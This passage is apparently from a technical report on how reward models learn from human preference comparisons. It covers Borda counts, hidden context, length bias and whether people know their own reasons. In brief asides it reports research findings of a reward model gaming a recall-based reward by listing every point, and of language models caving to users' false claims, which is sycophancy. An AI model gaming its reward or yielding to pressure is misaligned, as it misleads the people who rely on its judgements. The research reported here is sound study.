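p(a, b) = the share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), counting ties as half

Each context adds a win or a loss, whatever the size of the difference. Ana's 5 and her 1 therefore count equally.

The researchers prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by their Borda count:

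BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all responses b

A response's Borda count is essentially how often it would beat a randomly chosen rival. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower. The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is at its minimum, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model flexible enough to produce any set of scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the link between Bradley–Terry scores and Borda counts back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, though the older versions of the result assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

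With only two styles of comment to compare, a Borda count is a majority vote. In Ana's case, 70 arguments outvote 30 personal pieces.

### When the Borda count and the average disagree

The Borda count and the average value give the same ranking if the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every response. Ordinary carelessness may add variation like this, but Ana's condition doesn't, because it systematically changes the value of blunt comments relative to gentle ones.

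Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the two rankings differ.

| Response | Value | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 in every context | 2 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C in 60% of contexts and has by far the highest average, but B gets the highest score because it beats C in 90% of contexts. Xing's example of uneven attention had the same pattern. If the developer had never included C, A would have come first. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of aggregation is one reason trained models can feel like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety training.

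The same thing can happen across a population. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthier families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The researchers don't claim that an average is always better, since it can give a small group with extreme preferences a lot of influence. Another known weakness of Borda counts is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking their favourite's closest rival last.

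How much value a Borda count can lose depends on how closely people's choices follow their interests. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, with enough data, the average value of the Borda winner is at least

((2/s) · (1 − e^(−s)) / (1 + e^(−s)))²

of the best achievable average. Here s measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. When s is 1, people often pick the worse option by a small margin, and the guarantee is 85%. When s is 10, they rarely make a clear mistake, and it drops to 4%. These are worst cases, but they fit what happened when Ana wavered. Some inconsistency in people's choices gives the reward model information about strength that perfectly consistent choices would hide.

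A different loss function can't solve the problem in general. Suppose response A is always worth 0, and response B is worth 3 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half. B averages 1, so it is the better choice. If B is worth 1 in half of all contexts and −3 in the other half, it averages −1 and A is better. In both cases, people who choose the better response for each context pick B half the time, so the labels are identical and no algorithm can tell from them which response is better on average. Ratings avoid this, because regression converges on the average value. If Ana's ratings reflected how much harm harshness does, regression would favour gentle comments, but it would still favour them for every draft.

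### Learning a range of scores

A developer may at least want to know that a hidden context exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

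where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. In another version, the model assigns probabilities to ten possible scores.

A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low point in their ranges, such as the 1st percentile. Suppose one response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −3.7, compared with −0.2 for the second, so the developer would favour the second.

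The researchers tested this on comparisons published by Anthropic, in which people judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak (a prompt designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer). They also measured how often its scores matched people's judgments about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

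| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, ten possible scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten possible scores, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by a low percentile roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with ordinary training, but lowered helpfulness by two points. The method also measures how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. With ten possible scores, this share was 0.63 for the helpfulness labels, 0.53 for the harmlessness labels and 0.41 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture suggests that the method can detect an unlabelled mixture of standards, but the share for the harmlessness labels alone was not much higher, so a cut-off would be hard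 to set. The researchers scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot with the new reward model.

The method would help Ana less. If all her comparisons are between blunt and gentle comments, all the model can learn from a 70/30 split is that the fraction inside Φ is 0.52. It would need comparisons with other kinds of comment to learn which style has the wider range and how wide that range is. Even if it learned that bluntness is the risky style, a cautious developer would end up with gentle comments on every draft, because the range shows that people's reactions vary without showing that they depend on the kind of draft.

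### Can the reward model see the condition?

The 70/30 calculation assumed that the developer threw the drafts away. A reward model normally receives the prompt as well as the response, so what it learns depends heavily on where the condition is.

| Where the condition is | Example | What an ordinary reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Ana submits a whole draft that is clearly a memoir | Gentleness for memoirs, bluntness for arguments |
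| Only in the conversation | She submits one paragraph about a hospital, having said earlier that it belongs to a memoir | One style for all such paragraphs |
| In who is asking | Another writer wants blunt comments on memoirs too | Whichever style wins more comparisons |

When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained a reward model on Anthropic's original labels, they found no hidden context to study. Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness data were ordinary requests, so the reward model inferred from the prompt which standard to apply. The problem appeared only after the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. The simplest way to preserve Ana's condition is therefore to keep each draft with its pair of comments and collect enough pairs of both kinds.

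That doesn't work when the condition appears only in the conversation, as with the hospital paragraph. The same words could come from a memoir or from an article about visiting hours, and nothing in the prompt shows which. Many exceptions people state in surveys and interviews are like this. The developer has to copy the condition from the transcript into the reward model's input, much as Moral Graph Elicitation attaches a context to each ranking of two values.

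Even a complete draft is not enough when preferences differ between people. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the labels come from groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that remains however flexible the model is. The error grows as the groups' choices diverge. If 70% of people always choose the blunt comment on a memoir and 30% always choose the gentle one, the model's average loss can't fall below 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing at random. A model given each person's group could get close to zero.

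Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained ordinary reward models on three sets of comparisons from simulated users with different tastes. A small model that received no information about the user predicted choices with 49.9%, 58.4% and 48.8% accuracy, no better than chance on two of the sets.

### Giving the condition back to the reward model

The direct remedy is to change the reward model from r(x, y) to r(x, z, y), where z is a written description of the condition. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, tested how well this works. They use the economist Amartya Sen's term "basic" for a value judgement meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Ana's wish for gentleness is not basic, and Pitis and colleagues suspect that most preferences people express when comparing responses aren't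 either.

For a fair test, the researchers needed comparisons that nobody could get right without the context, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair share a prompt and two responses, but have different contexts that reverse which response is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and one about sales is better for a student preparing for a business competition. Some contexts were one-line criteria and others were short scenarios. People who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with the intended answers at least 95% of the time.

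The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model before and after further training, mostly on examples of this kind.

| Test | No context | With context | With context, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, one-line criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Matched pairs, scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Another set of ambiguous pairs | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
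| Chatbot Arena, context guessed by GPT-4 | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context inferred from the person's choice | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

The gains on the matched pairs are very large, but the examples are synthetic, and the researchers designed them to be easy to judge once the context was known. The third row is a better indication of how well the training carries over, because its test came from other researchers. Accuracy on that test still rose by about 11 points.

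On Chatbot Arena, where real people cast the votes, a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and responses added almost nothing. A context written with knowledge of the person's choice added much more, but it partly reveals that choice. A condition taken from an elicitation conversation, which Pitis and colleagues didn't test, would fall somewhere between these. The person states it before seeing the responses, so it isn't a guess and can't reveal their choice.

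Reward models also sometimes failed to follow the context they were given. When the context asked for bad responses to score higher, the original 7-billion-parameter model still agreed with people's normal choices on Chatbot Arena 64.8% of the time. Further training reduced this to 51.8%, and the best large model tested agreed 35.2% of the time. These are 2024 models, and current ones probably follow such instructions better.

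Other reward models also accept instructions when they score a response. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes one that reads a written principle, reasons about a set of responses and then scores and ranks them. A developer could give it Ana's rule about arguments and personal pieces without retraining it.

### Inferring the condition from past choices

If nobody has interviewed a person, a developer can try to infer what they want from comparisons they made earlier. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label their test set on behalf of five invented users, and then write a profile of each user from labelled examples. Averaged over the five users, their trained reward model predicted the labels with 52.8% accuracy without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two examples, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the user's actual profile. For these users, the model predicted preferences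 better from a written description than from a profile inferred from 32 comparisons. Real people may describe themselves less accurately than these profiles described the invented users.

Another option is to put a user's past comparisons directly into the reward model's input. Wang and colleagues tested whether models trained this way use the labels in those comparisons. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the user's history, which should reverse many predictions, but the models kept 86% of the predictions they had originally got right. One model did use the histories in some way, since they raised its accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53.3%. The researchers suspect that it learned shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had been asked before.

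Their remedy uses each past comparison to adjust some of the model's weights, which raises the scores of responses that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one. Swapping a label reverses the adjustment, so the model's predictions depend more on the labels. Swapping the labels now changed 78% of the correct predictions, and accuracy on the three sets of simulated users rose to 75.4%, 64.0% and 61.3%.

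*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports better results from giving examples as input. Its reward model improved by about 10% on a general benchmark as the number of examples rose from 1 to 64. When the examples were reversed, it followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. It was trained specifically to adapt to examples, which may explain why it did better than the models Wang and colleagues criticised.

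None of this guarantees that a model will recover a condition. Wang and colleagues' simulated users apply the same tastes to every prompt, whereas Ana's choices reverse depending on the draft. A model that summarised her history as "usually prefers blunt comments" would repeat the 70/30 mistake.

### Thinner data

Separating Ana's comparisons by condition leaves fewer for each. If she picks her preferred style p of the time in n comparisons, the standard error of the fitted gap is about

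1 / √(n · p · (1 − p))

With p at 0.8, the gap is 1.39. The standard error is 0.25 for all 100 comparisons, 0.30 for the 70 about arguments and 0.46 for the 30 about personal pieces. These errors are still small enough to tell which style she prefers in each case. But each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so five conditions would give 32 combinations with about three comparisons each.

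A real reward model applies what it learns about gentle wording in one combination to the others, so it doesn't learn each from scratch. Shen and colleagues use this systematically. They first train several scoring functions on a large collection of ordinary comparisons, with each function specialising in a different pattern of preferences. A small network called a router then weights the functions according to the context. Only the router needs examples with the context attached.

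Suppose one function favours bluntness and another favours gentleness, each with a weight of 0.5. Ana picks a gentle comment on a memoir. The blunt function gave that choice a probability of 0.1, and the gentle function gave it 0.9. The simplest version of the update multiplies each weight by its function's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the new weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The router learns to produce these weights in similar contexts. Shen and colleagues report that the full system performs as well as methods that need much more detailed labels. But it can only combine patterns in the original data, so an unusual preference may have no function to represent it.

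Stating a condition also reduces the number of comparisons a developer needs. Without the transcript, the developer would have to work out from labels that Ana's choices depend on whether a piece is personal, not on its length or the time of day.

### Recognising when a condition holds

Even when a reward model is given the condition, it must still infer whether the condition applies to the draft. Pitis and colleagues show that the total error is at most the error the model would make given the true context, plus the difference between its predictions for the true context and for the one it inferred. Suppose bluntness on a memoir is worth −5 to Ana and the model estimates −4, an error of 1 in how much she dislikes it. If the model also misclassifies the memoir as an argument, where it estimates +1, the misclassification adds 5, for a total error of 6.

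A model can fail at this step by using a preference where it doesn't belong or ignoring it where it does. The benchmark *PairPref* (2026) gives a model a user's preference and two situations, one where it should use the preference and one where it shouldn't. One of the benchmark's scores measures how well the model separates the two situations. A model that always or never uses the preference scores 0, and one that separates the situations perfectly scores 100.

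*BenchPreS* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art models that remember a user's preferences struggle to tell where those preferences belong when they write formal messages. Models that used preferences more often where they belonged also used them more often where they didn't. Extra reasoning and instructions to be selective changed how often models applied preferences, but neither fully solved the problem. These models were writing responses rather than scoring them, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models. But a model judge given "go gently when the piece is personal" has to make much the same decision, and may reward gentleness even when the piece isn't personal.

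It helps to decide whether a preference applies separately from scoring the response. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) has models mark each preference as one to apply or suppress in the current context, as a separate task from writing a response. A developer could likewise ask the judge whether Ana's draft is personal before asking it to score a comment, and check those answers against Ana's.

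The judge doesn't have to be perfect for this to be worthwhile. If it misclassifies a share e of both kinds of draft, the average value to Ana is

0.7 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 5 × e = 0.7 − 2.2e

With 10% of drafts misclassified, she gets 0.48, compared with 0 from gentleness everywhere. The advantage disappears at an error rate of about 32%. Wrongly favouring the blunt comment is worse for her than wrongly favouring the gentle one, so with these values the judge should favour the blunt comment only if it estimates a probability above five-sixths that the draft is an argument.

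## What does a reward model learn when the reasons are left out?

Suppose the developer records Ana's condition, so the reward model can distinguish her arguments from her other drafts. It still has to learn what she likes about the comments she picks. Blunt comments tend to be short, and in the pairs she happens to see, every comment she prefers on an argument is blunter and shorter than the other one. She chose them for their bluntness and would have accepted longer ones, but her labels don't record that.

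### Two features that vary together

Let a comment's score be

r = w_blunt · bluntness + w_short · brevity

and suppose the comment she prefers is always one unit higher on both. The gap between the two scores is then w_blunt + w_short. Each label gives one inequality on the weights, as before, but here every label gives the same one. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the sum, so any weights with the same sum fit her choices equally well. If training stops when the sum is 4, the reward model gives each of her choices a probability of 98%, however the 4 is divided.

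| w_blunt | w_short | Fit to her choices | Predicted chance that she picks a long blunt comment over a short gentle one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

The row that training arrives at depends on how strongly the reward model represents each feature, not on Ana. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two responses, so equal differences lead to the middle row. If the reward model represents brevity three times as strongly as bluntness, the weight on brevity grows three times as fast and multiplies a difference three times as large, so brevity accounts for nine-tenths of the gap. Length is easy to measure from a text, while recognizing bluntness takes some understanding, so reward models may often represent length more strongly.

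You might expect a few exceptions, such as some long blunt comments, to fix the problem. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that in general they don't. They assume a linear model that training moves only slightly from its starting point. There, the loss behaves like a regression that tries to give every pair the same gap. With that target set to 1, the weights minimise the average of

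(w_blunt · Δ_blunt + w_short · Δ_short − 1)²

Suppose the comment Ana picks is always blunter, by two units in half the pairs and by one unit in the rest. It is also one unit shorter in 90% of each kind of pair, and one unit longer in the other 10%. The best weights are about 0.51 for bluntness and 0.19 for brevity. Bluntness explains every choice, but no single weight on it gives a gap of 1 for both large and small differences, and some weight on brevity reduces the average error. The model would prefer a comment that is one unit shorter to one that is less than about 0.37 units blunter. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't change this, because the weights depend only on averages over the population of pairs.

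If bluntness were the only cause of Ana's choices and they varied exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the loss would be lowest with no weight on brevity, and the problem would disappear. Real choices rarely fit a formula that well. The researchers also tested a small Llama model that recommended hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer, but irrelevant details such as the street number had a correlation of 0.99 with it. According to their companion post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the trained model was right 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it.

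Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant ways, and to label them at random. When these ties made up 30% of the data, the three figures became 92%, 83% and 87%. For Ana, a tie could be a long comment and a short one that are equally blunt. Training on this tie pushes the gap between their scores towards zero, and with it the weight on brevity. The post argues that varied ties also help with irrelevant features that nobody has thought of, as long as the tied responses happen to differ in them. But the developer has to know that Ana would consider the two comments equally good, which is easier if the developer knows her reasons.

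### A taste for length

Length is probably the best-documented feature that reward models pick up in this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that preferred responses in public datasets tend to be longer, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained small reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons. In one of them, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 after Wu swapped 30% of the labels at random, which Wu interprets as a growing reliance on surface features. This fits an earlier finding by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, that irrelevant features and noisy labels can both make a model more likely to learn the wrong reward.

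Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. All five failed this test. An older model did no better than chance with the unpadded answers but favoured the correct answer at a high rate when it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded answers, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

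Correcting for length across all prompts doesn't recover people's reasons either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which two methods weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response. The label looks the same whether someone chose a longer response partly for its length, because they had asked for a detailed explanation, or only because it was better in other ways.

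Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". A model that already favours confident wording could learn from Ana's choices of blunt comments to favour it even more, and then reward a comment that is confidently wrong about her argument. The researchers reduced the length and hedging biases by finding the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to each and removing it, but this did not work well for sycophancy.

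### Asking which features mattered

The simplest way to find out why someone chose a response is to ask. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two options they preferred, which option they preferred on each feature, and which features had mattered. They trained a reward model on a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = (1 − β) · loss on choices + β · loss on features

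Both parts use the Bradley–Terry formula, the first with total scores and the second with the scores of single features. A β of 0.5 worked best.

They also used what people left out. If Ana says she chose a comment because it was blunt, the method assumes that length didn't matter to that choice. It creates a second pair by swapping the lengths, so that the blunt comment is now long and the gentle one short, and keeps her label. The two pairs together have the loss

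−log σ(w_blunt + w_short) − log σ(w_blunt − w_short)

For any given weight on bluntness, this is lowest when the weight on brevity is zero. One stated reason is therefore enough to determine the weight on brevity, which no number of labels like her first ones could do. The method makes a new pair for every combination of one or more unmentioned features, so five features give 31 new pairs from one answer.

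Peng and colleagues tested this on invented mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. Either one, three or all six features affected the reward. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than training on choices alone, and its advantage was largest when few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions that real people wrote.

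In a further study, 36 people's answers to questions about the mushrooms gave similar results. The 12 people who described the important features in words did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than the 12 who only made choices. With groups that small, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also didn't test whether people know their own reasons, because the researchers gave each participant a scoring scheme to follow.

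Assuming that people don't care about what they leave unmentioned is riskier in real conversations, where they leave out what they take for granted. Ana might mention only bluntness but still mind a 900-word comment. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, rather than assuming that length never matters. They also note that swaps are harder in text than in a list of mushroom features. A developer can't lengthen a blunt comment without adding content.

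### Training on people's critiques

People can also explain a choice in a written critique instead of picking features from a list, and a reward model that writes out its judgement can learn from it. Developers usually train these generative reward models by rewarding them for picking the response that the person picked. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can often pick that response for the wrong reasons. A model that guesses between two responses will be right half the time.

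One of their examples compares two explanations of the French Revolution. The reward model correctly picks the first, but its critique describes both as factually correct and praises the first one's structure. The human critic found historical errors in the second. The researchers measured how often a correct choice came with a flawed critique, using a model to compare each critique with a human one. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because some of the critiques may have been valid but different from the human's.

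Their remedy is to add a reward for matching the human critique:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the model picks the wrong response
- 1 + λ · m if it picks the right one

Here m is 1 if the model's main points match the person's closely enough and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the match counts. To measure the match, a language model extracts the main points of both critiques and calculates

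F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's points that the person also made, and R is the share of the person's points that the model also made. If the person made two points and the model made three, of which one was the same, P is 1/3, R is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. That falls short of the cut-off, since m is 1 only when F1 is above 0.5. The researchers avoided using R alone because it led to reward hacking, presumably because a model can raise R by listing every point it can think of.

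Flawed reasoning was much easier to spot with the human critique for comparison. On 49 cases that the researchers labelled, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared its main points with those of the human critique. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a model to predict the extra reward for comparisons that had labels but no human critiques.

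The finished 7-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate on all seven benchmarks when trained with the extra reward, by an average of 1.9 points (63.4% against 61.6%). The paper reports 64.8% instead of 63.4%, which doesn't match its own scores. When the researchers used the two reward models to train chat models, the chat model whose reward model was trained with critiques won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four judges. It also wrote shorter responses, so a preference for longer responses is unlikely to explain its lead.

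These critiques came from hired annotators, so the reward model learned what such people generally object to. A developer could use the same formula with Ana's own explanations. Before she has explained any choices, the developer would have to compare critiques with her transcript, which describes her general wishes rather than faults in a particular comment.

### Turning reasons into named dimensions

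*From Weights to Words*, which supplied the rating prompt described earlier, asks less of people. A language model writes the possible reasons, and people only correct what the system infers about them. The method prepares for a subject in five steps:

1. It draws pairs of options, from very similar to very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. A language model groups the reasons into a small number of dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one dimension runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".
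4. A model judge compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns its verdicts into scores.
5. A regression finds the direction in a text model's numerical representation that best predicts those scores.

The last step reduces the 4,096 numbers that represent an option to about ten named ones. The system can then describe a person's choices with ten weights, which it can estimate from a few choices far better than it could estimate thousands of weights.

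After each choice, the system shows the person what it infers about three dimensions. In one version, people affirm or remove each inference. In the other, they can change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The answers give an average weight w̄ for each dimension, with a removed inference counting as zero, and the fit then minimises

loss on choices + (λ/2) · Σ w² + (μ/2) · Σ (w − w̄)²

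The λ term penalises large weights, and μ sets how strongly the corrections count. If Ana removes "prefers short comments" whenever it appears, w̄ for brevity is zero. When several sets of weights fit her choices equally well, the last term favours those that put little weight on brevity.

The researchers tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. The table shows the gain in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points.

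| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding affirmed or removed inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding inferences people could re-rate | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gains came from the named dimensions, before people made any corrections. A language model's general idea of why people choose films helped more than what people added about themselves. Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

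The −0.7 for films is not significantly different from zero, but people in that group still clearly preferred the profile that included their corrections. As with the rules that CLIPR wrote, people's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts their choices. The method also has not been tested on people's choices between model responses. Its fifteen dimensions for model responses, which include conciseness and emotional resonance, covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15 to 17% in the other subjects.

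### Do people know their own reasons?

All these methods assume that people can say, or at least recognise, why they chose something. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choice by differences between the stockings, and none of them mentioned position.

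In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A later study did the same with answers to moral questions, and people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

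Wu repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of those comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The person then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

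Wu's setup made the swaps hard to catch. People could no longer see the two responses side by side, and they had no personal stake in the text. Their choices matched the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close calls. Some explanations also drew on the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered their reasons without noticing the swap. Ana would be more likely to notice if someone swapped a blunt comment on her own essay for a gentle one.

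The objection also applies to choices, so dropping the reasons and keeping the labels doesn't avoid it. A reward model trained on the stocking data would learn nothing useful about stockings, because position drove the choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels aren't preferences, because people can answer without having an opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

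Replacing people with model judges doesn't solve the problem either. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but some of the models relied on their own earlier explanation to do so. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims when it had explained its choice, but 51.7% when it had given only the choice. When Wu instead told the models that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

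### Testing a reason against later choices

A developer can check Ana's stated reason against her held-out judgements without settling whether she has accurate insight into her own mind, because the reason implies something about cases she hasn't seen yet. If she says that bluntness matters and length doesn't, she should pick a long blunt comment over a short gentle one. Suppose she would do so 90% of the time if her reason is right and 10% of the time if she really likes brevity. Three such choices in a row would then favour her stated reason by 9³, or 729 to 1. Even if the reason might be false, the developer can use it to choose which pair to show her. The criteria that CoVal's participants wrote after ranking responses could be used in the same way.

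*From Weights to Words* comes closest to a direct test. When people corrected the reasons that the system had inferred, predictions of held-out choices improved in three of four cases, by 2.3 to 4.5 points. That would be surprising if people's reasons were pure invention. The gains are modest, though, and people were correcting proposed reasons rather than giving their own. The gain from human critiques in Wang and colleagues' experiments is less direct evidence, because it shows that critiques help to predict what people in general prefer, not what the person who wrote them will choose next.

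The timing of the judgements also matters. Wu cites experiments in which people who had defended a swapped choice later chose in line with it, and in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Ana could invent a reason for her first choice and then follow it for the rest of the session, so the reason would predict her choices without having caused the first one. *From Weights to Words* collected all 20 choices in a single session of 10 to 15 minutes, so its results can't rule this out. Judgements that Ana made before anyone asked for her reasons, or some weeks afterwards, would be a better test. If she still follows the invented reason after a month, it has arguably become her preference.

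Her choices can't show whether every reason she gives is true. She said that harshness makes her stop writing, which is a claim about what she does after reading a comment. She might pick the gentle comment every time because it is more pleasant to read, yet finish her essays whichever one she gets. To find out, the developer would have to check whether she goes back to the draft after a harsh comment.

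## Can the whole transcript be used instead, and how is any version tested?

Every form of training data described so far drops part of what the person said. A developer can avoid this by giving a language model the full transcript each time it scores a response. The reward becomes r(x, T, y), where x is the prompt, T the transcript and y the response. GATE used this method for its predictions, on narrow topics. In Ana's case, the model would have all four of her sentences, including her reason for wanting gentleness and her doubt about rewriting. It could still misread them, or guess about things she never mentioned.

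### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that uses a whole conversation as the reward model. It is meant to teach an agent a value, such as respect, as one person understands it. In one test, four agents each own a quarter of a small grid scattered with apples and garbage. The blue agent earns points for picking apples, and the person judges whether it treats the others respectfully.

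The conversation starts with what the researchers call the preference construction loop:

1. The system sorts recordings of the agent's behaviour into clusters and picks the most typical one from each, so that the person sees varied examples.
2. The person explains in one to three sentences whether the agent acts respectfully in each example.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. It might guess that respect means staying in one's own orchard, and ask whether stealing apples should count too.
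4. The person corrects the guess and responds to the suggestions. If this changes their view, they can explain the examples again.

The uncertainty reduction loop then looks for cases that the conversation hasn't settled. A language model reads the whole conversation and a text version of each new recording, and gives a probability p₁ to "respectful" and p₀ to "disrespectful". Its uncertainty is

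U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

U is 0.02 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.9 if they are 0.55 and 0.45. The system asks the person about the recording with the highest U, adds their explanation to the conversation and repeats until U is below a threshold for every recording. To save time, the researchers allowed each participant only one pass through each loop.

The reward model is the language model with the complete conversation in its prompt. It returns 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀, and 0 otherwise. This step discards much of what the transcript preserved, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. Two acceptable responses get the same reward, so training can't favour the better one. A developer could use p₁ as the reward, but the probability that a comment is gentle doesn't measure how gentle it is.

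The uncertainty loop would probably pick out comments that rewrite Ana's sentences, because she left that question open. Asking her about them makes sense, but U can't distinguish a model that lacks information from a person who hasn't decided, and the loop ends only when the model is confident.

### What the two studies found

In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo talked to the system about respect and then labelled 50 recordings, 20 of which served as the test. Blair and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on recordings the person labelled respectful and the accuracy on those they labelled disrespectful, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The system scored 68%, and a version without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course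 or swerve when either choice would harm someone. Ordinary accuracy was 65% with the reflective dialogue and 53% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 27 points.

People meant very different things by "respect". The researchers identified 12 features that participants used, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. One person relied on that feature alone, three people used seven features each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, no better than chance.

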